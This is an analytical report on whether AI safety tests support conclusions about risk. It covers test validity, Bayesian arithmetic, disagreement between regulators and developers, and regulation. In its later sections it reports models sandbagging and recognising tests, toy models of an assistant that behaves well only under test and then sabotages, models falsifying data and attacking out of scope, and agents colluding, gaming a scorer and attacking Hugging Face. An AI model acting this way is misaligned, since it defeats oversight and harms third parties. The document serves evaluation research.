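Even a million clean trials are weak evidence of safety if the test does not resemble the situations in which the model might cause harm. Such a test has low validity, meaning that its score does little to support the conclusion someone draws from it. If a model fails only in situations that the test never samples, a perfect score puts no limit on how often it will fail in use.

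Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that AI benchmarks lack the validity of ordinary product tests. Engineers know which factors determine the outcome of a car crash, such as speed, acceleration and construction, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at a lower speed. Drug regulation also rests on a causal theory, which scientists revise when a drug causes unexpected harm. No comparable theory explains why a language model refuses one request and grants another, so nobody knows which differences between the test and real use will matter. On this view, regulators who approve models on their benchmark scores will certify unsafe systems.

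Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters, punctuation and the wording of the instructions. When they gave these versions to 11 models, most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and one model's varied by 20. Some models refused a request in one format and answered it in another.

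The experiment is good evidence against relying on a single wording. It is weaker evidence that prediction is impossible, because an evaluator can sample many wordings and report the spread, as Stanovsky and colleagues did. The models tested were also small, open and well behind the frontier.

Other research also raises doubts about what safety scores measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked the same models. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed, but those labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. This may be partly because a label such as "bias" covers several different things. Even so, a regulator cannot assume that a model that scores well on one bias benchmark will score well on another, let alone behave well in use. *How Should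 AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed relied on isolated, single-turn exchanges, and that few had scores calibrated against real-world outcomes.

The best reply to Stanovsky and colleagues is that we can measure the link between a model's test results and its behaviour in use without explaining it. Depp, in *Certified Uncertain*, opposes licensing AI models on the basis of tests, but points out that trial evidence about a drug has some value even when we don't fully understand how the drug works. Trials can be informative because their patients resemble later patients, and because doctors can check afterwards whether the predictions held.

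In a similar effort at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They counted failures in 20 categories, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and used the counts to forecast how often each would occur after release. Across several releases, the typical forecast differed from the actual rate by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In 13 cases where a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts.

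The method also made some bad forecasts. For GPT-5.4, it underestimated by a factor of 21 the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Overall, its forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming that each failure would be as common as in the previous model. They were more accurate only for failures whose rates changed substantially, although those are the ones a regulator would most want to know about.

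Outside evaluators cannot normally see private conversations, but they can try to predict a model's failure rates from public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that was two to three years old. Their forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. Those failures are close to the behaviours that worry evaluators such as METR.

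OpenAI's results show that tests can predict fairly common failures in ordinary conversation, but not that they can predict rare catastrophes. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a record of past conversations may contain no serious attempt to build a biological weapon. For such risks, regulators lack both a causal theory and enough observed failures to make predictions without one, so the argument from validity still largely applies.

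### Why success and failure on a capability test are unequal evidence

A model's failure on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring, but it is usually much weaker evidence than success. A model that has the capability can fail for many reasons, such as poor tools or a refusal, while a model that lacks it will rarely succeed.

Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in half of the models that have it and gives a false positive for 1% of the models that lack it. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.01, or 50, and raises a 10% prior to 85%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5, and lowers the prior only to 5.3%, so the regulator with a 5% threshold would still refuse approval. Better elicitation makes a negative result more informative. If the evaluator could draw out the ability in 95% of the models that have it, a negative result would lower the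 risk to about 0.6%.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests show the least a model can do, and put no upper limit on its ability unless the model cooperates. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the conditions under which they tried to elicit the capability. Some developers have in effect accepted this limit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each warned that their evaluations could not rule out certain harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. The Consensus judges that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

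High scores also need interpretation. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that benchmarks can exaggerate ability because they leave out many of the complications of real work. A high score on a virology exam is strong evidence that a model can answer exam questions, but weaker evidence that it could help a novice through months of laboratory work.

The asymmetry also holds only when the question is whether a model can do something at all. If the question is how often it misbehaves, a single bad result can be reassuring. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time should give about five in 520 prompts, so finding only one is evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

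### Measured error rates

To calculate a likelihood ratio, a regulator needs to know how often a test flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones. No one appears to have published both figures for a complete dangerous-capability evaluation of a frontier model. Measuring the detection rate requires a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The false alarm rate is even harder to estimate because it requires models known to be safe.

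The closest experiment to a full measurement was done at Anthropic on a different kind of evaluation, its pre-release audit for signs that a model is working against the company. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor had two hours to tell them apart, and identified all five correctly. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence on the other two.

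He had found clear examples of sabotage, so this was not luck. But five models are too few to estimate the audit's general error rates well. With 95% confidence for each figure, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the other two models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they were doing, so a real one might be harder to catch.

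*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models, with much less success. The researchers built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment provides no false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms, a clean audit at these catch rates would lower a 10% prior only to 6.7% with chat access and 4.5% with the best tool, so the regulator's approval of the model would depend entirely on which tool was used.

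Some published error rates describe only part of a test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated grader against 600 human-labelled answers and reported how often the grader wrongly marked an attack as successful or unsuccessful. These rates are useful, but even a perfect grader would not show whether the evaluators had tried the right attacks. Publishing only one of the two rates can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that on R-Judge, a benchmark of how well models recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents, a rule that always answered "unsafe" scored better than five of the models. Such a rule catches every dangerous case but also flags every safe one, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and its answers should not change a belief about risk.

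Without measured rates, reviewers have to estimate likelihood ratios by judgement, and careful reviewers may decline to give a number. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers considered using likelihood ratios but reported none, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead they graded the evidence in words, judging that the model's poor results gave "moderate confirmation" that it lacked the necessary stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked that stealth in actual use.

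## Can tests bring regulators and developers to agree about risk?

A shared test result can narrow or widen a disagreement about risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its new model is dangerous at 1%, and the regulator puts it at 20%. Both accept that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the developer's estimate falls to 0.2% and the regulator's to 5.3%. The gap between them shrinks from 19 percentage points to 5, so they seem to be converging.

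The regulator's odds that the model is dangerous were about 25 times the developer's before the test, and they still are, because both multiplied their odds by the same likelihood ratio. If the model had failed, the developer's estimate would have risen to 7.5% and the regulator's to 67%, a gap of 59 points. A pass seems to produce agreement only because it pushes both estimates towards zero, where there is less room to differ.

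If regulators and developers can agree on what to do, they may not need to agree on the probability of harm. Suppose both would release a model if they put the risk below 5%. Both would hold it back after a single fail and release it after two independent passes, since the second pass would lower the regulator's estimate to 1.2%. In practice their thresholds will probably differ too, because the developer profits from a release and other people bear most of the harm.

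### When they disagree about the test

Now suppose the regulator thinks the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, perhaps because the evaluator had little time or poor tools. A pass then barely affects the regulator's estimate:

| | Developer | Regulator who trusts the test | Regulator who doubts the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| After a pass | 0.2% | 5.3% | 18% |
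| After a fail | 7.5% | 67% | 33% |

A pass raises the ratio of the doubtful regulator's odds to the developer's from 25 to 99. It would take 14 independent passes to bring this regulator's probability below 5%. A fail reduces the ratio to about 6, because the developer trusts the test and has to take a bad result seriously. A regulator therefore benefits from getting the developer to endorse a test before anyone knows the result.

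Experiments can settle a dispute about a test's catch rate fairly easily, unlike a difference in priors. If evaluators ran the test on five models known to be dangerous and it caught four, that result would be 64 times as likely if the catch rate were 80% as if it were 20%. A regulator who had been 90% sure of the 20% rate would then give it a 12% chance. The two sides could still disagree about whether the five models resembled a real threat.

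People may also fail to use an accuracy figure they have been given. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received an AI system's recommendations of "over 21" or "under 21", and some also received information about its accuracy. The system's "over 21" answers were right 73% of the time. Informed participants estimated 71% on average and the others 65%, so the information made their estimates more accurate. But it made no meaningful difference to how much they changed their minds in response to the system's recommendations. If regulators behave the same way, publishing a test's error rates will do less to bring them into agreement than the arithmetic suggests.

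### Do repeated tests produce agreement?

In the standard theory of learning, enough evidence overcomes any difference in priors, provided that neither side starts by ruling out the truth. Suppose a dangerous model would pass 20% of a long series of independent tests and a safe one would pass 90%. Both sides will eventually be able to tell from the pass rate which kind of model this is, and their estimates of the probability that it is dangerous will approach either 0% or 100%. The regulator's odds will still be 25 times the developer's, but the difference between one in a billion and 25 in a billion is too small to matter.

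Agreement depends on regulators and developers knowing how the test results relate to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even slight uncertainty about this can prevent agreement.

Their simplest example translates easily to AI testing. Suppose the developer is almost certain that each test gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the regulator is almost certain that the figure is 75%. Both allow a very small chance that the true figure could be anything. After many thousands of tests, 80% of the results indicate that the model is safe. The developer expected this of a safe model, so it becomes nearly certain that the model is safe. The regulator expected 75% for a safe model and 25% for a dangerous one. After so many tests, luck can't explain the difference between 75% and 80%, so the regulator concludes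 that it had misunderstood the tests and goes back to its prior of 20%.

In a model that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, two people initially give a claim probabilities of one third and two thirds. Their final probabilities differ by at least one third, whatever the evidence. Before seeing it, each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth themselves and that the other person will not.

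The example is artificial, since a real regulator would probably accept 80% as close enough to 75%. With smoother beliefs, agreement depends on how quickly someone's confidence falls as the test's accuracy moves away from what they expected. Agreement survives if confidence falls rapidly, as in a normal distribution, but lasting disagreement is possible if it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when uncertainty about the tests is small, the two people's beliefs come very close together for a long time before they separate. This intermediate period matters in practice because regulators only ever see a finite number of tests.

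For AI, however, the uncertainty is large. Without measured error rates, two reasonable people could hold very different views of what a pass means. As in the example, people who get a surprising result may change their opinion of the test instead of the model. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar case, the search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments. A safety test that flagged every new model would lose credibility in the same way.

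David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who agree on which events are possible will eventually make the same predictions about future evidence. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people can agree about future evidence without agreeing about what it means. A developer and a regulator might make the same prediction about a model's next virology score and still disagree about whether a model with that score could help a terrorist. Repeating the test would not settle this disagreement. The developer and regulator would need evidence connecting the scores to harm.

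### Which results would change people's minds?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for evidence that would bring opposing camps together. In April and May 2023, their team at the Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, and two were experts in the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

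The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their risk estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

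The participants also forecast how more than 30 possible events would change their estimates. The one that would do most to bring the two sides together was a finding by an outside evaluator. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median answers were:

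| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe before the answer is known | 0.1% | 25% |
| Risk if an evaluator reports these abilities | 1% | 25% |
| Risk if no evaluator does | 0.1% | 22.8% |

A positive finding would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the median sceptic but 1 for the median concerned participant, to whom it would give no information. Some in the concerned group thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others were reassured that evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030. Even people who accept that a test result is correct can therefore disagree about what it means.

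Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning what evaluators found would remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing. For the pair used in the calculation, a positive finding would have widened the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the concerned member would have become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more.

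Tests may also give less clear answers than expected. METR's verdict on rogue deployments in early 2026 was mixed, so both people who doubt the risk and people who worry about it could find support in it.

A law requiring tests before release would have changed neither group's median estimate. This is reasonable, because a requirement to test gives no information about the results. Participants gave more weight to the opinions of people they already trusted. The most informative event for the sceptics was superforecasters becoming more worried, and for the concerned group it was well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried. The change in the researchers' views would have reduced the concerned group's median to 6% and left the sceptics' unchanged. An evaluator that only one side trusts may therefore change only that side's estimate, however good its tests are.

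The sample was small, and the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement. None took part as a regulator judging a particular model, and whether a catastrophe happens by 2100 is a much more distant question than whether to approve a release. Tests should do more to bring people to agreement on questions closer to what the tests measure.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) provides some evidence that tests can. In this pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then estimated the chance again, supposing that evaluations had shown AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which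 narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would not have brought participants closer to agreement about risk. Many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027, so they would have had no reason to change their minds.

The experts and superforecasters agreed about the speed of progress but not about harm. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each of four extreme outcomes, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and the world's energy use halving or doubling in a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each. Both groups' estimates rose when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. METR treats these results as only suggestive, because there were few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

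In biology, experts said that test results would change their estimates considerably. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters about human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that the risk would return close to its original level if models were protected against jailbreaks and their weights kept private, and if orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials were screened. Two people could therefore agree about a model's test score and still disagree about the risk, if only one of them expected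 these measures to work.

These are all predictions about how people would react to imaginary results, and they may find reasons to discount a real one. One way to check is to ask people before a real experiment how they would respond to its results. Before a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts stated how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Regulators and developers could do the same before an evaluation, which would make it harder for either to dismiss an unwelcome result.

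### How do officials respond to test results?

There appears to be no published study of how officials change their estimates of risk after seeing an AI evaluation. Few studies have examined even their general opinions about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on the subject. The earlier study asked 690 local officials about uses of AI such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery. Neither study examined how national regulators respond to a report on a frontier model.

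Evidence from the public is only loosely relevant. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of existential risk from AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. This may mean that specialist regulators would also be harder to persuade than newcomers, but the audience had chosen to attend and was responding to a persuasive event, not a test result.

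A researcher could give officials realistic evaluation reports with different results, error rates and funders, and ask them to estimate the risk before and after reading. Without such experiments, the main evidence of what officials believe is what governments do after a finding, which is uncertain evidence because officials may also act in response to public pressure or commercial interests.

### Regulating without agreement

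A regulator that can approve or refuse a model does not have to persuade the developer to agree about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model to work out what such a regulator should do when the developer is more optimistic about the risk and neither side's prior is based on better information.

In their model, one developer sells an AI system to N identical households over two periods. Each user gains a net value v, but each use also harms other people. Call the expected harm from one user to each household h. The regulator should approve a full release if:

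v ≥ (N + χ) × h

Here χ is the developer's own exposure to the harm, from 0 if it does not suffer at all to 1 if it suffers as much as a single household. Left alone, the developer releases the system whenever v ≥ χ × h, using its own lower estimate of h. It is too willing to release the system because it ignores the harm to everyone else and also expects less harm.

Economists usually recommend taxing harm to others. If the regulator and developer agreed about the risk, the government could charge the developer for all the damage after it happened, but this fails when they disagree. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion to its developer and would cause $100 billion of damage if it were dangerous. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, so it expects $20 billion of damage and wants to stop the release. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects a bill of only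 $1 billion and goes ahead. Bankruptcy makes the problem worse, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Charging the $20 billion in advance would prevent this release. But the regulator may want a limited trial, and a tax is a poor way to get one of the right size. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it will run a larger one than a pessimistic developer facing the same tax. To correct for this, the regulator would have to base the tax on what the developer believes. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

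Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule avoids the problem. If the regulator expects little harm, it allows a full release immediately. Otherwise it allows a trial with a limit on the number of users. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because any developer more optimistic than the regulator will want to sell as many licences as the limit allows.

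The limit balances what the regulator can learn against the harm the trial might do. In the model, a trial with m users has a (m/κ)^α chance of producing useful information, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and α is between 0 and 1. If κ were one million and α were 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users would have a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 a 50% chance. For rare catastrophes, κ might be close to the whole population, and a small trial would reveal very little. Outside evaluation has the advantage that testers can look for dangerous abilities without exposing the public to them.

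The result is "optimal" only by the regulator's own beliefs, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare using the regulator's estimate of harm. They also assume that the developer is never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator is wrongly alarmed, the rule will block useful products. They acknowledge that companies might capture the regulator, that harm is difficult to measure, and that compliance costs could discourage innovation. They consider liability after the fact a relatively effective alternative where developers know much more about the risk than the regulator does, disagreement is limited, and courts can enforce damages.

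The rule also requires that a release can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If a release is irreversible, the theoretical model has no trial stage, and the regulator has to approve or refuse the system based only on its prior beliefs. An evaluation before release is then the only way for the regulator to learn more.

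Companies have begun to limit releases without such a rule. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer limiting access to learn about risks. But in their model, a developer limits access voluntarily only when it expects a release to cost it more than it earns, and it then chooses a larger trial than the regulator would.

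A regulator with legal power over releases still needs a test it trusts. The doubtful regulator in the earlier example would still put the risk at 18% after a pass and refuse approval, whether or not the developer agreed. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a successful trial produces an honest public signal, so their model does not cover cases where the developer influences the results or the AI system behaves differently during the trial.

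## What is a passed test worth if the model can tell it is being tested?

A passed test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators may pass a model they would otherwise have failed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode.

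### Three ways to get a false pass

A dangerous model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, can pass falsely by behaving well only when it is being tested. The same ability is harmless in a well-behaved model, which acts the same whether or not it is being tested.

A model passes a test of dangerous capabilities by scoring low, so it can pass by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this by giving OpenAI's o3 a set of questions and letting it discover that a high score would stop its release. The released version deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training, according to a March 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo. Apollo also found sandbagging in GPT-5 and in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

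A model can score low because it lacks the ability, because it is failing on purpose (sandbagging), or because the evaluators didn't draw out what it can do (weak elicitation). Someone who sees only the score can't tell which. Better tools and more time will fix weak elicitation, but they may do nothing about sandbagging.

A good test can lose most of its value even if only some dangerous models recognise it. The earlier Test A flagged 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a pass reduced the risk that a model was dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. Suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave safely during it. The test then flags only 40% of dangerous models, and a pass reduces the risk only to 6.9%. If more than about 28% of dangerous models can do this, a regulator that accepts at most a 5% risk has to refuse even the models that pass. If 90% can, the risk after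 a pass is 10.2%, slightly higher than before the test, because dangerous models fail less often (8%) than safe ones (10%).

### A thousand tests of a strategic model

Kovařík and colleagues work through an example in which a company tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times. If the company sees no insecure code, it releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. The company initially assumes a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, here meaning disposed to write insecure code once released.

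Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, both in tests and in use. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, while an aligned assistant always passes. Passing every test therefore lowers the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant would choose when to misbehave. If it can always recognise a test, it writes secure code all 1,000 times and is certain to pass. Aligned and misaligned assistants then produce the same record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, however many tests of the same kind are run. After passing, the misaligned assistant can sabotage all 10,000 uses.

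Now suppose the company makes its tests indistinguishable from real use. The assistant has to choose one probability of misbehaving, p, for every input. If it gains nothing from release unless it misbehaves, it will choose p to maximise its chance of passing multiplied by the amount of insecure code it can expect to write afterwards:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000

The misaligned model's best choice is p = 1/1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing. The risk of misalignment after a pass is then 27%, far higher than the original assurance implied, but a misaligned assistant would write insecure code only about 10 times in 10,000 uses. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the chance of passing and the risk after a pass would hardly change, but the expected number of insecure outputs in 10,000 uses would fall to about one. Realistic tests can therefore protect the public even if they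 fail to identify a misaligned model, because the model has to behave well almost all the time to have a reasonable chance of passing.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually can't tell tests from real use but sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in one or the other. If 1% of real uses contain such a clue and no tests do, the assistant's best strategy is to behave perfectly until it sees one. It passes any number of tests and then writes insecure code about 100 times. The company is better off if only the tests contain clues, because the assistant may then take inputs without a clue for real use and misbehave, and some of those inputs will be tests.

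| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Risk of misalignment after a pass | Insecure outputs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | below 1 in 20,000 | about 100 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |
| Never recognises tests | 37% | 27% | about 10 |
| Recognises 1% of real uses | 100% | 50% | about 100 |

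Kovařík and colleagues offer these as toy models. The strategic versions assume the assistant has consistent aims and cares only about what happens after release, which may be too pessimistic for current models. All the toy models assume the company notices every piece of insecure code, which is too optimistic because a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake. The collapse applies only to reassuring results, because a model that demonstrates a dangerous ability has it, whether or not it recognised the test.

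### How often do models recognise tests?

One way to measure test awareness is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of AISI and the research programme LASR Labs, did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

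Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Weak elicitation can also make the scores too low, since questions that worked well for one model understated another's score by up to 0.08.

Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought and count how often it mentions that it might be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two such counts, one by Apollo during a three-day assessment before Astra's release and one by OpenAI in a simulation. In the simulation, Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each picked up 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff's past work. In the March study, OpenAI and Apollo also tracked test awareness through part of o3's training. Li and colleagues cite a similar measurement by Anthropic.

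| Model | Setting | Share of samples that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Alignment tests during training | rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's measurements during training | rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 9.6% |

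The rise in o3 came before any safety training, so the model did not learn to recognise alignment tests by practising on them. But the rates depend heavily on the tests, and they do not rise with every release. Forkast reported that in an earlier round of Apollo's tests, the rate was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator also cannot put these percentages straight into the Test A calculation, because they are the share of samples in which a model mentions a test. The calculation needs the share of dangerous models that would behave well because they thought they were being tested.

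A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests and grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Anthropic's figures, reported hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the model had a good chance of cheating the grader. Astra's figures may be too low for the same reason, since OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' had.

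### What evaluators do with such results

Apollo believed that the low failure rates in its assessment of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised the tests and the assessment was so short. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none. By the rule of three, that would normally put its failure rate in such runs below 0.015%.

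In February 2026 Apollo Research had gone further and declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its list of past work, *Scheming research*. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that the model's strong evaluation awareness was one of the reasons. Declining was more useful to regulators than a pass, which they might have relied on.

Awareness of being tested also makes a model's bad results harder to interpret. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not yet tell whether Astra attacked only when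 it correctly believed that nothing was real. If so, the results would be much weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test. AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside the permitted scope.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a capability test led to a real attack because the agents taking it optimized so hard to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a "capture the flag" benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

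METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and the attackers got into private records and code. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

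Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, explains that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and disqualify any obtained by cheating. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to trick it.

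The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, which METR judged a stronger motive than stealing the answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI had never set up the check they were worried about, and they could have got full marks with the flags they already had.

These agents seem to have been aiming for the score itself, unlike the assistant in Kovařík and colleagues' example, which behaves well in tests so that it can misbehave after release. A model that aims for the score may cheat flagrantly on a capability test and behave perfectly on an alignment test it recognises, because good behaviour scores well there. This tendency may be common, since Apollo reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more inclined to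 seek reward.

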